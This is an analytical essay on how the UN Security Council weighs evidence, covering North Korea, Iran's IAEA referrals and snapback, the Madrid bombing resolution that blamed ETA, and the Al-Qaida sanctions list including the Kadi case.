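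That conclusion deserves less weight than it seems to, because the team took only a week and relied heavily on the first investigation. Observers from Sweden, Switzerland and Poland found the team's work professional and objective, but the team kept them out of the intelligence briefing and gave them edited versions instead. The observers recommended better access to classified material. The ambassador's letter was also dated two weeks after the Council issued its statement.

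North Korea accused the South of fabricating the evidence and asked to send its own inspectors. South Korea replied that the bodies set up under the armistice should handle the matter, but North Korea rejected this. Russia sent naval experts to South Korea but never published their findings. A leaked summary in the South Korean press suggested the experts suspected a mine. China did not endorse the investigation, and even after the Council acted, China Daily's *UNSC issues statement on ROK ship sinking* (2010) attributed the loss to "an unexplained explosion".

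On 9 July the Council issued a presidential statement, which requires the agreement of all fifteen members and cannot impose sanctions. In the statement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Attack on Republic of Korea Naval Ship ‘Cheonan’* (2010), the Council condemned "the attack" and expressed deep concern "in view of" the finding that North Korea was responsible. It also noted North Korea's denial and called for peaceful measures against "those responsible" without naming them.

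Each side could interpret the statement in its own favor. The White House's *Statement on the UN Security Council Presidential Statement on the Cheonan* called it an endorsement of the investigation, while North Korea's ambassador called it a diplomatic victory. Council members had agreed that an attack had endangered regional peace, but they avoided the language of Article 39. China would not accept a text that directly blamed North Korea, according to an article republished by Global Policy Forum, and the other members preferred an ambiguous statement to none.

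The Council had received far more forensic evidence about the *Cheonan* than about the 2006 test, but this time North Korea denied responsibility. More evidence might not have changed China's mind. Still, China and Russia had a respectable reason for doubt because the intelligence was secret. Including them in the investigation from the beginning might have removed that reason.

### The Panel of Experts

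In 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Council adopted resolution 1874, which created a standing group of investigators called the Panel of Experts to help the committee overseeing the sanctions. The Panel investigated who was breaking the sanctions and how, and recommended responses. It did not decide whether North Korea threatened the peace. It began with seven members and later had eight, including one from each permanent member of the Council.

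The Panel had no power to compel testimony and could not investigate freely inside North Korea. It used governments' reports, seized cargo, company and customs records, ship-tracking data, satellite images and interviews. After Panama stopped a North Korean ship in 2013 and found Cuban arms under its cargo of sugar, the Panel inspected the weapons and studied the ship's documents.

In 2006 a Council working group recommended methods for such panels, including the use of verified documents and a chance for those accused to reply. The North Korea Panel took these as its working standard. It wrote to the states and companies it suspected, often printed their answers, and indicated when a claim came from a government rather than from its own inquiries.

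The UN panel of experts on North Korea was careful about evidence in one of its last investigations. Three of its members travelled to Ukraine to examine debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January 2024. They concluded that it was a North Korean ballistic missile, but reported that they could not independently establish who had launched it or from where. Ukraine blamed Russia, very likely correctly, but the experts kept that accusation separate from their own findings.

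The Panel reported names, ships and methods to the committee that members without large intelligence services could not have discovered alone. Its reports also helped banks, insurers and port authorities spot sanctions evasion. But the committee worked by consensus, so China or Russia could keep a name off the sanctions list however good the evidence was.

### The vetoes and the new monitoring team

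The Council adopted all its sanctions resolutions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017 unanimously. In the last of them, resolution 2397 of December 2017, it decided to further restrict North Korea's oil supplies if the country launched another intercontinental ballistic missile, but it did not make those restrictions automatic. North Korea did so in 2022, and the United States proposed tighter sanctions. On 26 May, thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it, arguing that more sanctions would not help.

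On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions themselves. It also had a more direct interest in ending the mandate, since the experts were investigating its purchases of North Korean weapons. The Panel shut down on 30 April.

The sanctions remained in force because, like those on Libya, they had no expiry date. The Panel's mandate, however, had to be renewed by a vote every year, so one permanent member could end the monitoring but not the sanctions.

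In October 2024 eleven governments created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the United Nations. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. It described shipments of up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds to Russia in 2024, and the deployment of more than 11,000 North Korean troops. A second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Koreans working abroad as computer programmers under false identities. It estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025.

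Russia cannot veto the team or its findings, and the eleven governments can share intelligence more freely than they could with a panel that included Russian and Chinese experts. But all eleven are allies or close partners of the United States, so a sceptical government has more reason to suspect bias. The team also has no UN mandate to back its requests for cooperation from other states. The eleven governments can impose their own sanctions on the people it identifies, but only the Council or its committee can make those sanctions binding on every UN member.

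## Iran: sanctions that followed inspectors' reports

Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon or announced that it had one. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on it in December 2006, two months after the first sanctions on North Korea, inspectors had proved that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for years, but they had much weaker evidence that the work was for a bomb. In 2015 the Council agreed to lift the sanctions, subject to a rule known as snapback. Once invoked, the rule would restore the sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked it in 2025, and the permanent members have argued ever since about whether the sanctions are in force.

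### From the inspectors to the Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out how a state is referred to the Security Council. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds that the state has broken its safeguards obligations, it must call on the state to correct the breach and must report the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this process as "clear, straightforward, and automatic" in theory, because the Statute uses "shall" throughout. Article III.B.4 separately requires the agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence.

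A state can be in non-compliance without diverting any material to weapons, for example by failing to declare an experiment. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance in the history of safeguards.

Iran's breaches did not lead automatically to a referral to the Security Council. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and by November 2003 the Director General had reported Iran's breaches to the Board in detail. The Board deplored them but did not find Iran in non-compliance. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a referral might have ended the suspension.

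Iran broke the arrangement in August 2005 by restarting a plant at Esfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). Russia and China abstained. The Board cited the same breaches as the 2003 report, so it had learned little new about them, but Iran's behaviour in the negotiations had changed.

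Even then the Board put off telling the Council until 4 February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment research at Natanz. According to the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy's *Iran and the Security Council*, the Board asked the Director General to send the Council all the IAEA's reports and resolutions on the matter. This time Russia and China voted in favour.

Iran complained that the referral was political, and it had reason to question the Board's consistency. In 2004 the Board learned that South Korean scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without declaring it, but it made no finding of non-compliance. The Board had reasons to be more lenient with South Korea, whose experiments were much smaller and which cooperated once they came to light, but Article XII.C does not mention leniency.

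### What inspectors had proved and what they suspected

The November 2003 report established that Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium in 1991 without declaring it, used some of it in undeclared experiments, tested centrifuges with uranium gas, and separated a small amount of plutonium. It admitted much of this after inspectors confronted it with inconsistencies in its account. Building the Natanz plant without declaring it was not clearly a breach, because the rules Iran had then accepted did not require it to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

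The same report stated that the IAEA had so far found no evidence linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. It added that, because Iran had concealed so much, the agency would need time before it could conclude that the country's nuclear programme was peaceful.

Evidence of weapons work began to appear in 2005. Inspectors saw that Iran had a document about casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape with little use outside a bomb. Iran said the smugglers who sold it centrifuge technology had included the document without being asked. The United States also supplied files, reportedly from a laptop, that seemed to describe explosives tests and a redesigned missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The IAEA could not yet authenticate them, and for some time it could not show Iran copies of all the material because the governments that had supplied it objected.

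In its September 2005 resolution, the IAEA Board kept Iran's proven breaches fairly separate from doubts about its intentions, much as it had with North Korea in 1993. The Board based the finding of non-compliance on the safeguards breaches, then cited Iran's "history of concealment" and the resulting "absence of confidence" in its peaceful purposes as raising questions for the Council. It did not claim that Iran was building a weapon.

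### The resolutions of 2006 to 2010

The Council began with a presidential statement on 29 March 2006 urging Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran did not, and on 31 July the Council made the suspension mandatory, giving Iran a month to comply or face possible sanctions (United Nations, 2006). Only Qatar voted against. According to Spies and Burroughs, its ambassador objected mainly to the timing, because Israel and Hezbollah were at war in Lebanon and the region was "in flames". Qatar saw no harm in waiting a few days for Iran to answer an offer of talks.

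| Resolution | Date | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Orders Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. No sanctions. |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Bans trade in sensitive nuclear and missile goods, freezes assets, creates a sanctions committee. |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Bans Iranian arms exports and freezes the assets of more people and organisations, including a state bank. |
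| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Bans some listed officials from travelling and widens the ban on nuclear and missile goods. |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Bans sales of major weapons to Iran and work on nuclear-capable missiles, creates a panel of experts. |

The Council adopted resolution 1835 in September 2008, which repeated its demands without adding sanctions. The Council never banned Iranian oil. The oil embargoes that hurt Iran most came from the United States and the European Union acting on their own.

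Iran had a clearer path to sanctions relief than Iraq had. The Council promised in resolution 1737 to suspend the sanctions if Iran suspended enrichment, and inspectors could easily see whether centrifuges were turning. Iran did not have to prove that it was hiding nothing to have the sanctions suspended, but it would have had to satisfy the IAEA Board on all the open questions before the Council ended them permanently.

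Iran refused to suspend enrichment. It argued that the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which in its view includes enrichment. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) concludes that Iran did not comply with most of what the resolutions required.

### The missing determination

The Council did not call Iran's nuclear programme a threat to the peace in any of these resolutions. In resolution 1696, acting under Article 40, it said it was "concerned by the proliferation risks" of the programme and determined to prevent an "aggravation of the situation". It used similar wording in resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions under Article 41.

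The lack of an express determination looks like a defect, because the Council needs a determination under Article 39 before it can impose sanctions, and a risk may fall short of a threat. Chapter VI of the Charter covers situations "likely to endanger" peace, and under that chapter the Council recommends solutions but does not impose them. If a "proliferation risk" were enough for Chapter VII, it would be hard to see what Chapter VI was for. The omission was also deliberate, since the Council had made an express determination about North Korea in October 2006, between its first two resolutions on Iran.

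Spies and Burroughs argued in July 2006 that the Council was departing from an orthodox reading of the Charter, under which it must find a threat before it uses Article 40. Another objection was that temporary measures under that article are supposed to leave everyone's rights and claims unchanged, but an order to stop enriching uranium suspended the right that Iran claimed.

The usual reply is that the Council made the determination by implication. Article 39 requires no particular wording, and the Council can use Article 41 only if a threat exists, so members who voted for sanctions under that article must have accepted that one did. Reed (2006) went further and treated the adoption of resolution 1696 as the determination itself. At the July meeting the United States called Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons a direct threat to peace, but one member's speech is poor evidence of what the other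 fourteen thought.

The reply is probably enough to uphold the resolutions. A court would start by presuming them valid, and no Council member that voted for the sanctions claimed that they had no basis. The promise to leave Iran's rights untouched appears only in Article 40, so it no longer applied once the Council moved to Article 41 in December.

Still, because the determination was only implied, the Council did not say what the threat was, and Iran had no specific accusation to answer. The threat could have been secret weapons work, the ability to enrich uranium, or Iran's defiance of the Council, and members could vote for the same sanctions while disagreeing about which. Russia and China wanted this vagueness, and it secured their votes. They remembered how the United States and Britain had used earlier resolutions to justify invading Iraq, and they insisted on citing only the articles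 that exclude force. In resolution 1696 the Council even stated that it would have to take further decisions before imposing any sanctions.

### Whether the suspicion was right

In December 2007 the American intelligence agencies published the main conclusions of a new estimate. They judged with high confidence that Iran had run a nuclear weapons programme and halted it in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. By "programme" they meant weapon design and secret enrichment, not the declared work at Natanz. Two years earlier the same agencies had judged that Iran was determined to build a bomb.

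If the estimate was right, Iran had stopped its weapons work three years before the first sanctions. The Council nevertheless added more sanctions in March 2008. It could do so without contradicting itself because Iran was still enriching uranium in defiance of the Council's orders.

In November 2011 the IAEA attached an annex to one of its regular reports setting out what it knew about possible military work. The agency had more than a thousand pages of documents, information from over ten governments, and the results of its own inquiries, and it found this information "credible" overall. The annex described work on detonators, on setting off explosives evenly around a sphere, and on fitting a nuclear payload to a missile. Most of this work had belonged to an organised programme that ended in 2003, but some of it might have continued.

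The agency issued its final assessment in December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal described below. It concluded that Iran had done coordinated weapons work before the end of 2003 and some work afterwards, but had not got beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material to such work. The Board then ended its consideration of the issue.

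The question reopened in 2018, when Israeli agents took a large archive of documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents indicated that Iran's effort before 2003 had aimed at building several warheads, which sounds more serious than a feasibility study. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared.

The suspicion was broadly right about the past but, as far as anyone has shown, largely out of date by the time the Council acted on it. If the Council had declared in 2006 that Iran was building a bomb, it would probably have been wrong. The evidence could support a claim of "proliferation risks", because enrichment brings a country closer to a weapon whatever its leaders intend. The same centrifuges that make reactor fuel can go on to make material for a bomb.

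### How snapback works

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and more intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed the deal six days later in resolution 2231, and the earlier resolutions lapsed in January 2016 after the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps.

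Western governments worried that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231 dealt with this:

1. A state participating in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another participant. No other government has to agree, and the resolution sets no standard of proof.
2. The notification starts a period of thirty days. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
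3. The Council votes on that draft. Like any other decision of substance, it needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If the Council has not adopted it when the thirty days end, at midnight Greenwich time, the old resolutions apply again exactly as before.

In the third step, the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a permanent member can end the relief with a veto, and one that wants to protect the country can't use its veto to block the sanctions as it normally would. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". Every permanent member keeps its veto, but Russia and China gave up their ability to block these particular sanctions when they voted for resolution 2231. A future AI treaty could copy the device only if the permanent members were willing to do the same.

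Snapback also changes who decides the facts. In 2006 at least nine Council members had to be persuaded that Iran's conduct justified sanctions. Under resolution 2231, one government can begin restoring sanctions based on its own belief about Iran's conduct, and it will succeed if a single permanent member is willing to veto a resolution keeping them lifted.

The rule about who may trigger snapback soon caused a dispute. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the United States tried to extend an arms embargo that was about to expire, but only one other Council member voted in favor. It then announced that it was triggering snapback, arguing that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected this, and the Council's president declined to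 act on the notification. Almost every government continued to act as if the UN sanctions had not been restored. The American reading of the text had some basis, but few governments wanted to let a country enforce a deal it had publicly abandoned.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The agency had concluded that the sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board said it therefore could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, according to the text quoted by the Saudi Gazette. As in 2005, it put off the report to the Council. The UK government (2025) told the Board that the resolution left the report's timing and content to be decided later.

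Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran accused the Board of giving them a pretext. The timing alone does not prove this, since an operation on that scale takes months to plan. But the Board's finding did not support a claim that Iran was about to build a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said during the strikes that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. In March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon.

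Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium did alarm inspectors. The IAEA estimated that just before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. If enriched further, the stockpile would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%.

The Council met during the twelve days of fighting and adopted nothing.

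### Snapback in 2025

The provisions of resolution 2231, including the snapback mechanism, were due to end on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback by notifying the Council on 28 August, early enough for the process to finish before the deadline. They had offered to wait if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

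South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, put forward the draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. It failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025). Russia and China then proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months, to 18 April 2026, to allow more time for talks. That draft failed by the same margin on 26 September. Algeria and Pakistan voted with Russia and China, while Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to Iran International's *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback* (2025).

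No permanent member needed the reverse veto, because neither draft came near nine votes. The thirty days ran out at 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, which was midnight GMT, so some accounts date the return of the sanctions to the 27th and others to the 28th.

Inspectors had measured Iran's enrichment, and Iran did not deny exceeding the limits. It argued that the deal allowed it to stop meeting its commitments once the United States had reimposed sanctions. Iran, Russia and China therefore challenged the legality of the notification, and Sedehi sets out their arguments.

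The objectors' strongest argument concerns procedure. Under the JCPOA, a complaint goes to a joint commission of the parties, then to foreign ministers and an advisory board, before anyone takes it to the Security Council. The three European governments started that process in January 2020 but never completed it. The objectors say Resolution 2231 must be read together with the JCPOA because the JCPOA is attached to it. The Europeans are in an awkward position because they had told Iran that it could not cut back its commitments without exhausting the same procedure.

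However, paragraph 11 of the resolution asks only for a notification. In it, the Council expressed an "intention" to take account of any opinion from the advisory board, which suggests that the drafters did not expect there always to be one. Governments that designed a thirty-day emergency procedure for restoring sanctions are also unlikely to have meant Iran to be able to delay it by arguing about the earlier stages.

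The objectors also said that the Europeans had acted in bad faith and had failed to deliver the trade that the deal promised. They quoted the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, where the Court wrote that a party that "disowns or does not fulfil its own obligations" cannot keep the rights that go with them. This legal argument is weaker, because the Court has been wary of requiring claimants to have clean hands and the Europeans, unlike the United States, never left the deal. Iran could also point to an inspection agreement it had signed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, but under resolution 2231 a notification stands even if the accused state has started to cooperate.

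On balance, the text supported the three governments' reading, and the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored. Russia objected that the Secretariat had no right to take sides. RFE/RL (2025) reported that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia and China considered the matter permanently closed on the expiry date, 18 October. No court has ruled on the dispute. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but it would not be binding.

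### War and a second referral

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger military operation against Iran. Iran fired back at Israel and at several countries that host American forces, and the Council held an emergency meeting the same day. On 11 March it adopted resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. Bahrain had drafted it for the Gulf states and Jordan. According to Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Iran*, the Council determined that Iran's strikes on those countries were a breach of international law and "a serious threat to international peace and security".

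This time the Council found something very close to a threat to the peace without citing Chapter VII, whereas in 2006 it had used Chapter VII without finding a threat. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal website, noted that the wording follows Article 39 and that the missing citation does not settle whether the resolution binds Iran. There was no similar uncertainty about the evidence, because the missiles had landed and nobody disputed who had fired them.

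The Council made no determination about the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war, and the United States could have vetoed one. Al-Jbori (2026), in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, concludes that determinations depend more on the permanent members' interests than on the facts. That is fair for the United States, but Russia and China let the Council condemn a country they usually protect.

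The Council made no new finding about the nuclear programme. A ceasefire and a memorandum signed in June collapsed within weeks. In September the United States destroyed five Iranian tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to send the Council its finding of June 2025. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). By then the enriched uranium mattered more than the old traces. Iran had not accounted for its stock or let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the agency believed that more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% remained at one of those sites.

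The *Gleaner* also carried the argument that Iran cannot allow inspections while it is at war. That is a reasonable excuse for keeping inspectors away from a site that might be bombed again, but it does less to explain why Iran has not sent the IAEA the written account of the uranium that the Board asked for in June. Iran may fear that the account would be used as a target list, or it may not know how much uranium survived. Nobody outside Iran can currently say where all of the material is, and the Council is no better placed to find out than before the referral.

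### Whether anyone applies the restored sanctions

Some states treat the sanctions as being in force again. The European Union and Britain reinstated their own measures within days of snapback. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker at a Council meeting in 2026 said that states from several regions had begun sending the sanctions committee exemption requests and notifications. They would have no reason to do so if they thought the sanctions had lapsed.

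Russia and China regard the sanctions as void. This matters a great deal for the arms embargo because they are the countries most likely to sell Iran advanced weapons. Sedehi expects that other governments may also decline to apply the sanctions, citing the dispute.

Russia and China can also disable the committee that is supposed to enforce the sanctions, because it includes every Council member and works by consensus. A single objection within ten days stops any decision the chair proposes. Even a meeting's agenda needs everyone's agreement, so the committee cannot add names to its list or pursue a violation. On 9 June 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council itself from discussing the subject, but members approved the agenda by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, in a procedural vote that could not be vetoed. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran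 Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the United States complained that the two were blocking the committee's regular report, and Liberia proposed that the Secretariat temporarily report in the committee's place.

The dispute spread to other Council business. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that in August the Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees for 2026. Massoud also reported that, the day after the IAEA's referral, Russia and China opposed a new attempt to revive the Iran committee.

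The panel of experts was formally restored along with the sanctions, but Council members never agreed on whom to appoint. Its mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026. On 17 September eleven members voted to extend it, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Snapback had reversed the effect of the veto only for the return of the old resolutions. Extending the panel's mandate required an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

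Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. If the Council had to create it, Russia and China could veto that too. The governments that monitor North Korea had avoided a veto by setting up their team outside the United Nations.

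## Terrorism: the wrong culprit in Madrid and the sanctions lists

On the morning of 11 March 2004, ten bombs exploded on four commuter trains in Madrid and killed 191 people. About eleven hours later, in resolution 1530, the Security Council condemned the attacks as "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA", an armed Basque separatist group that had been killing people in Spain since the 1960s but had nothing to do with these bombings.

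The Council usually avoids accusations this specific. It sanctioned Libya for failing to respond to demands and Iran over "proliferation risks", and neither finding depended on who had done what. Resolution 1530 contained a plain claim about a past act, so a court could later show it was false.

### A five-minute meeting

The Council met at 12:35 p.m. in New York and adjourned at 12:40, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Condemns Madrid Terrorist Bombings* (2004). All fifteen members voted in favour. Spain, then an elected member, had asked for the text to name ETA. The members had no way to check the accusation, as Leopold (2004) reported for Reuters that day, and the others took Spain's word for it. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said Spain had reached its judgment and "we have no information to the contrary". By that reasoning an accusation counts as true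 until someone disproves it, and nobody could have disproved this one in a few hours. ETA could not answer the charge before the Council either, since Article 32 of the Charter allows only states to be invited.

Germany questioned whether it was wise to name anyone. Algeria's ambassador, Abdallah Baali, said after the vote that it would be "really embarrassing" if another culprit emerged within two days (Deen 2004, *U.N. Loses Face Over Hurried Vote on Spain Bombing*). Secretary-General Kofi Annan condemned the bombing that day without naming a perpetrator. The Council had named no group when it condemned the attacks of September 11 and later ones in Bali and Moscow. It made an exception this time because Spain's foreign minister, Ana Palacio, "lobbied furiously" for one, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Annan chides council for blaming ETA Madrid blasts*.

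Spain's suspicion was reasonable at first. Less than two weeks earlier, police had stopped ETA members driving about half a tonne of explosives towards Madrid. But the government also had a strong political interest in blaming ETA. It faced an election in three days, and voters might see an Islamist attack as a result of its support for the invasion of Iraq, which most Spaniards had opposed. Deen quotes a message, first published by the newspaper *El País*, in which Palacio told Spanish embassies to "use any opportunity to confirm ETA's responsibility". Spain's ambassador to the UN, Inocencio Arias, said that the government had acted in good faith, and that every political party had blamed ETA in the first hours. Both accounts could be true, because the government may have sincerely believed ETA was responsible and still claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed.

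### A resolution nobody corrected

Signs of a different culprit appeared the same day. Police found detonators and a cassette of Koranic verses in a van near a station where the bombers had boarded. The interior minister announced the find that evening, after the Council had voted. Three weeks later, seven of the main suspects blew themselves up as police closed in on their flat outside Madrid.

In October 2007 a Spanish court convicted two Moroccans and a Spanish former miner of the most serious charges. One of the Moroccans had placed explosives on a train, and the miner had supplied stolen explosives. The presiding judge found "no proof pointing to the presence of ETA" (Drago, *Court Confirms ETA Not Involved in Madrid Train Blasts*, 2007). The explosives came from a mine in Asturias and were not the kind ETA typically used. The court acquitted seven people, including an Egyptian whom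 DW's *40,000-Year Sentences* (2007) described as a suspected mastermind. After a long trial with hundreds of witnesses, the court ruled out ETA but could not identify who had ordered the attack.

José María Aznar, the prime minister at the time of the bombings, told a parliamentary inquiry that Spain had suffered an attack by "Islamic terrorism", according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house. But his party kept suggesting for years that ETA had somehow been involved.

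Spain took about a month to withdraw the accusation fully. On 15 March, Arias wrote to the Council that his government had been "firmly convinced" of ETA's guilt but that new evidence suggested "other lines of investigation", according to Scoop's *Spain Explains ETA Reference After Madrid Attack* (2004). The letter contained no apology. Later that month he told reporters that the Council had rushed to its conclusion because Spain had pushed it and added, "We have to apologize for that" (United Nations, 2004). In April he wrote again to say he regretted the request. The German ambassador, who held the Council's presidency that month, replied that there would be no further action, according to the Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Spain regrets getting UN to blame ETA for Madrid bombing*.

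The Security Council never amended *Resolution 1530 (2004)*, and the UN's online library still summarises it as a condemnation of attacks "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA".

The mistake had few legal effects. The Council regarded the bombing as a threat to the peace "like any act of terrorism", so that part of the resolution would be valid whoever was responsible. The Council did not cite Chapter VII or impose sanctions, and it asked states to help find the perpetrators, which they could do without believing ETA was guilty. The vote was largely a gesture of sympathy, according to VOA's *Security Council Acted Hastily Blaming ETA for Train Bombing, says Annan*, but the Council could have shown the same sympathy without naming a culprit.

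O'Donnell (2006), in *Naming and Shaming*, argues that the episode should worry international lawyers because it raises the question of how easily a state can manipulate the Council. The other fourteen members assumed that Spain was acting in good faith. The Council had no procedure for checking, and it did not create one afterwards. The error did ETA little harm, since Spain and the European Union already treated it as a terrorist organisation. The same kind of error can do far more damage when the Council puts a person on a sanctions list.

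### How a person gets onto the list

The best-known list began with a demand to hand over a suspect, much like the one made to Libya. In resolution 1267 of October 1999, the Council determined that the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, threatened the peace by failing to meet its demands, including that they stop sheltering terrorists. It ordered them to surrender Osama bin Laden, whom American prosecutors had charged over the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in Africa, and it froze Taliban funds. A year later it extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates and told a committee to keep a list of them. In 2002 it dropped the link to Afghanistan, so the committee could list Al-Qaida supporters anywhere. In 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, and in December 2015 it extended the original one to ISIL (Islamic State), as Sievers and Daws (2016) record in *Expansion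 of the mandate of the Al-Qaida sanctions committee to include ISIL*.

The committee has the same fifteen members as the Council. Any UN member state can propose a name, with a statement explaining how the person is associated with one of the groups, for example by financing, recruiting or supplying weapons for it. The name goes on the list if no committee member objects within ten working days. A single objection blocks it, and a committee member can also put a proposal on hold while it asks for more information.

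Members do not need to see the intelligence behind the proposal. The proposing state decides how much to share and can keep parts of its statement confidential. Under the committee's guidelines, a criminal charge or conviction is not necessary, because the sanctions are meant to prevent attacks, not to punish anyone. The committee also does not warn the person in advance, since someone who knew a freeze was coming could move the money first.

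After September 11 the process was even quicker. Members then had 48 hours to object, and most were reluctant to challenge an American request. In November 2001 the committee listed Al Barakaat, a network through which many Somalis abroad sent money home, along with three Swedish citizens connected to its Swedish branch. The staff of the American commission on the September 11 attacks later found little evidence that the network had financed Al-Qaida. The committee removed two of the Swedes in 2002, after their government took up their case, and the third in 2006.

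Every state must freeze a listed person's assets, refuse them entry or transit, and prevent anyone from supplying them with weapons. The freeze has no end date and covers future income, so an employer cannot pay wages without permission. In December 2002 the Council allowed governments to release money for food, rent, medicine and lawyers if they notified the committee and it did not refuse. In January 2010, when the UK Supreme Court struck down parts of the British system for enforcing such freezes, Lord Hope described the people affected as "effectively prisoners of the state". The rules also affected their families, because a wife who gave her husband money for groceries might be committing a crime.

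Getting off the list was much harder than getting on. *United Nations Security Council terrorism and the rule of law* describes how every committee member had to agree to remove a name, and none had to give reasons for refusing. A person could be listed if no member objected, but a single government could then keep him on the list indefinitely. That government might well have proposed the listing itself, particularly if it was a permanent member of the Council and so always had a seat on the committee.

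The committee was still adding names in March 2026, when it listed Abd el Hamid Salim Ibrahim Brukan al-Khatouni (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry*, 2026). In August it amended 21 existing entries (UN Security Council, 2026).

### Yassin Kadi and the European courts

The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001. Two days later the European Union froze his assets by adding him to the annex of a regulation. Neither body told him what evidence it had. He could not sue the Security Council, so he asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation.

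He lost in 2005. The lower court held that the EU had to carry out the Security Council's decision. It also held that judges could check the decision only against the basic norms of *jus cogens*, and it found no violation of them.

On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It held that the regulation, as an EU law, had to respect fundamental rights whatever its origin. The court did not review the Security Council's resolution, which kept its force in international law. It said the EU could freeze Kadi's money without warning, but then had to tell him why within a reasonable time and let him respond. The EU had done neither, and without its reasons the judges could not review the freeze. They annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat, but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct these failures.

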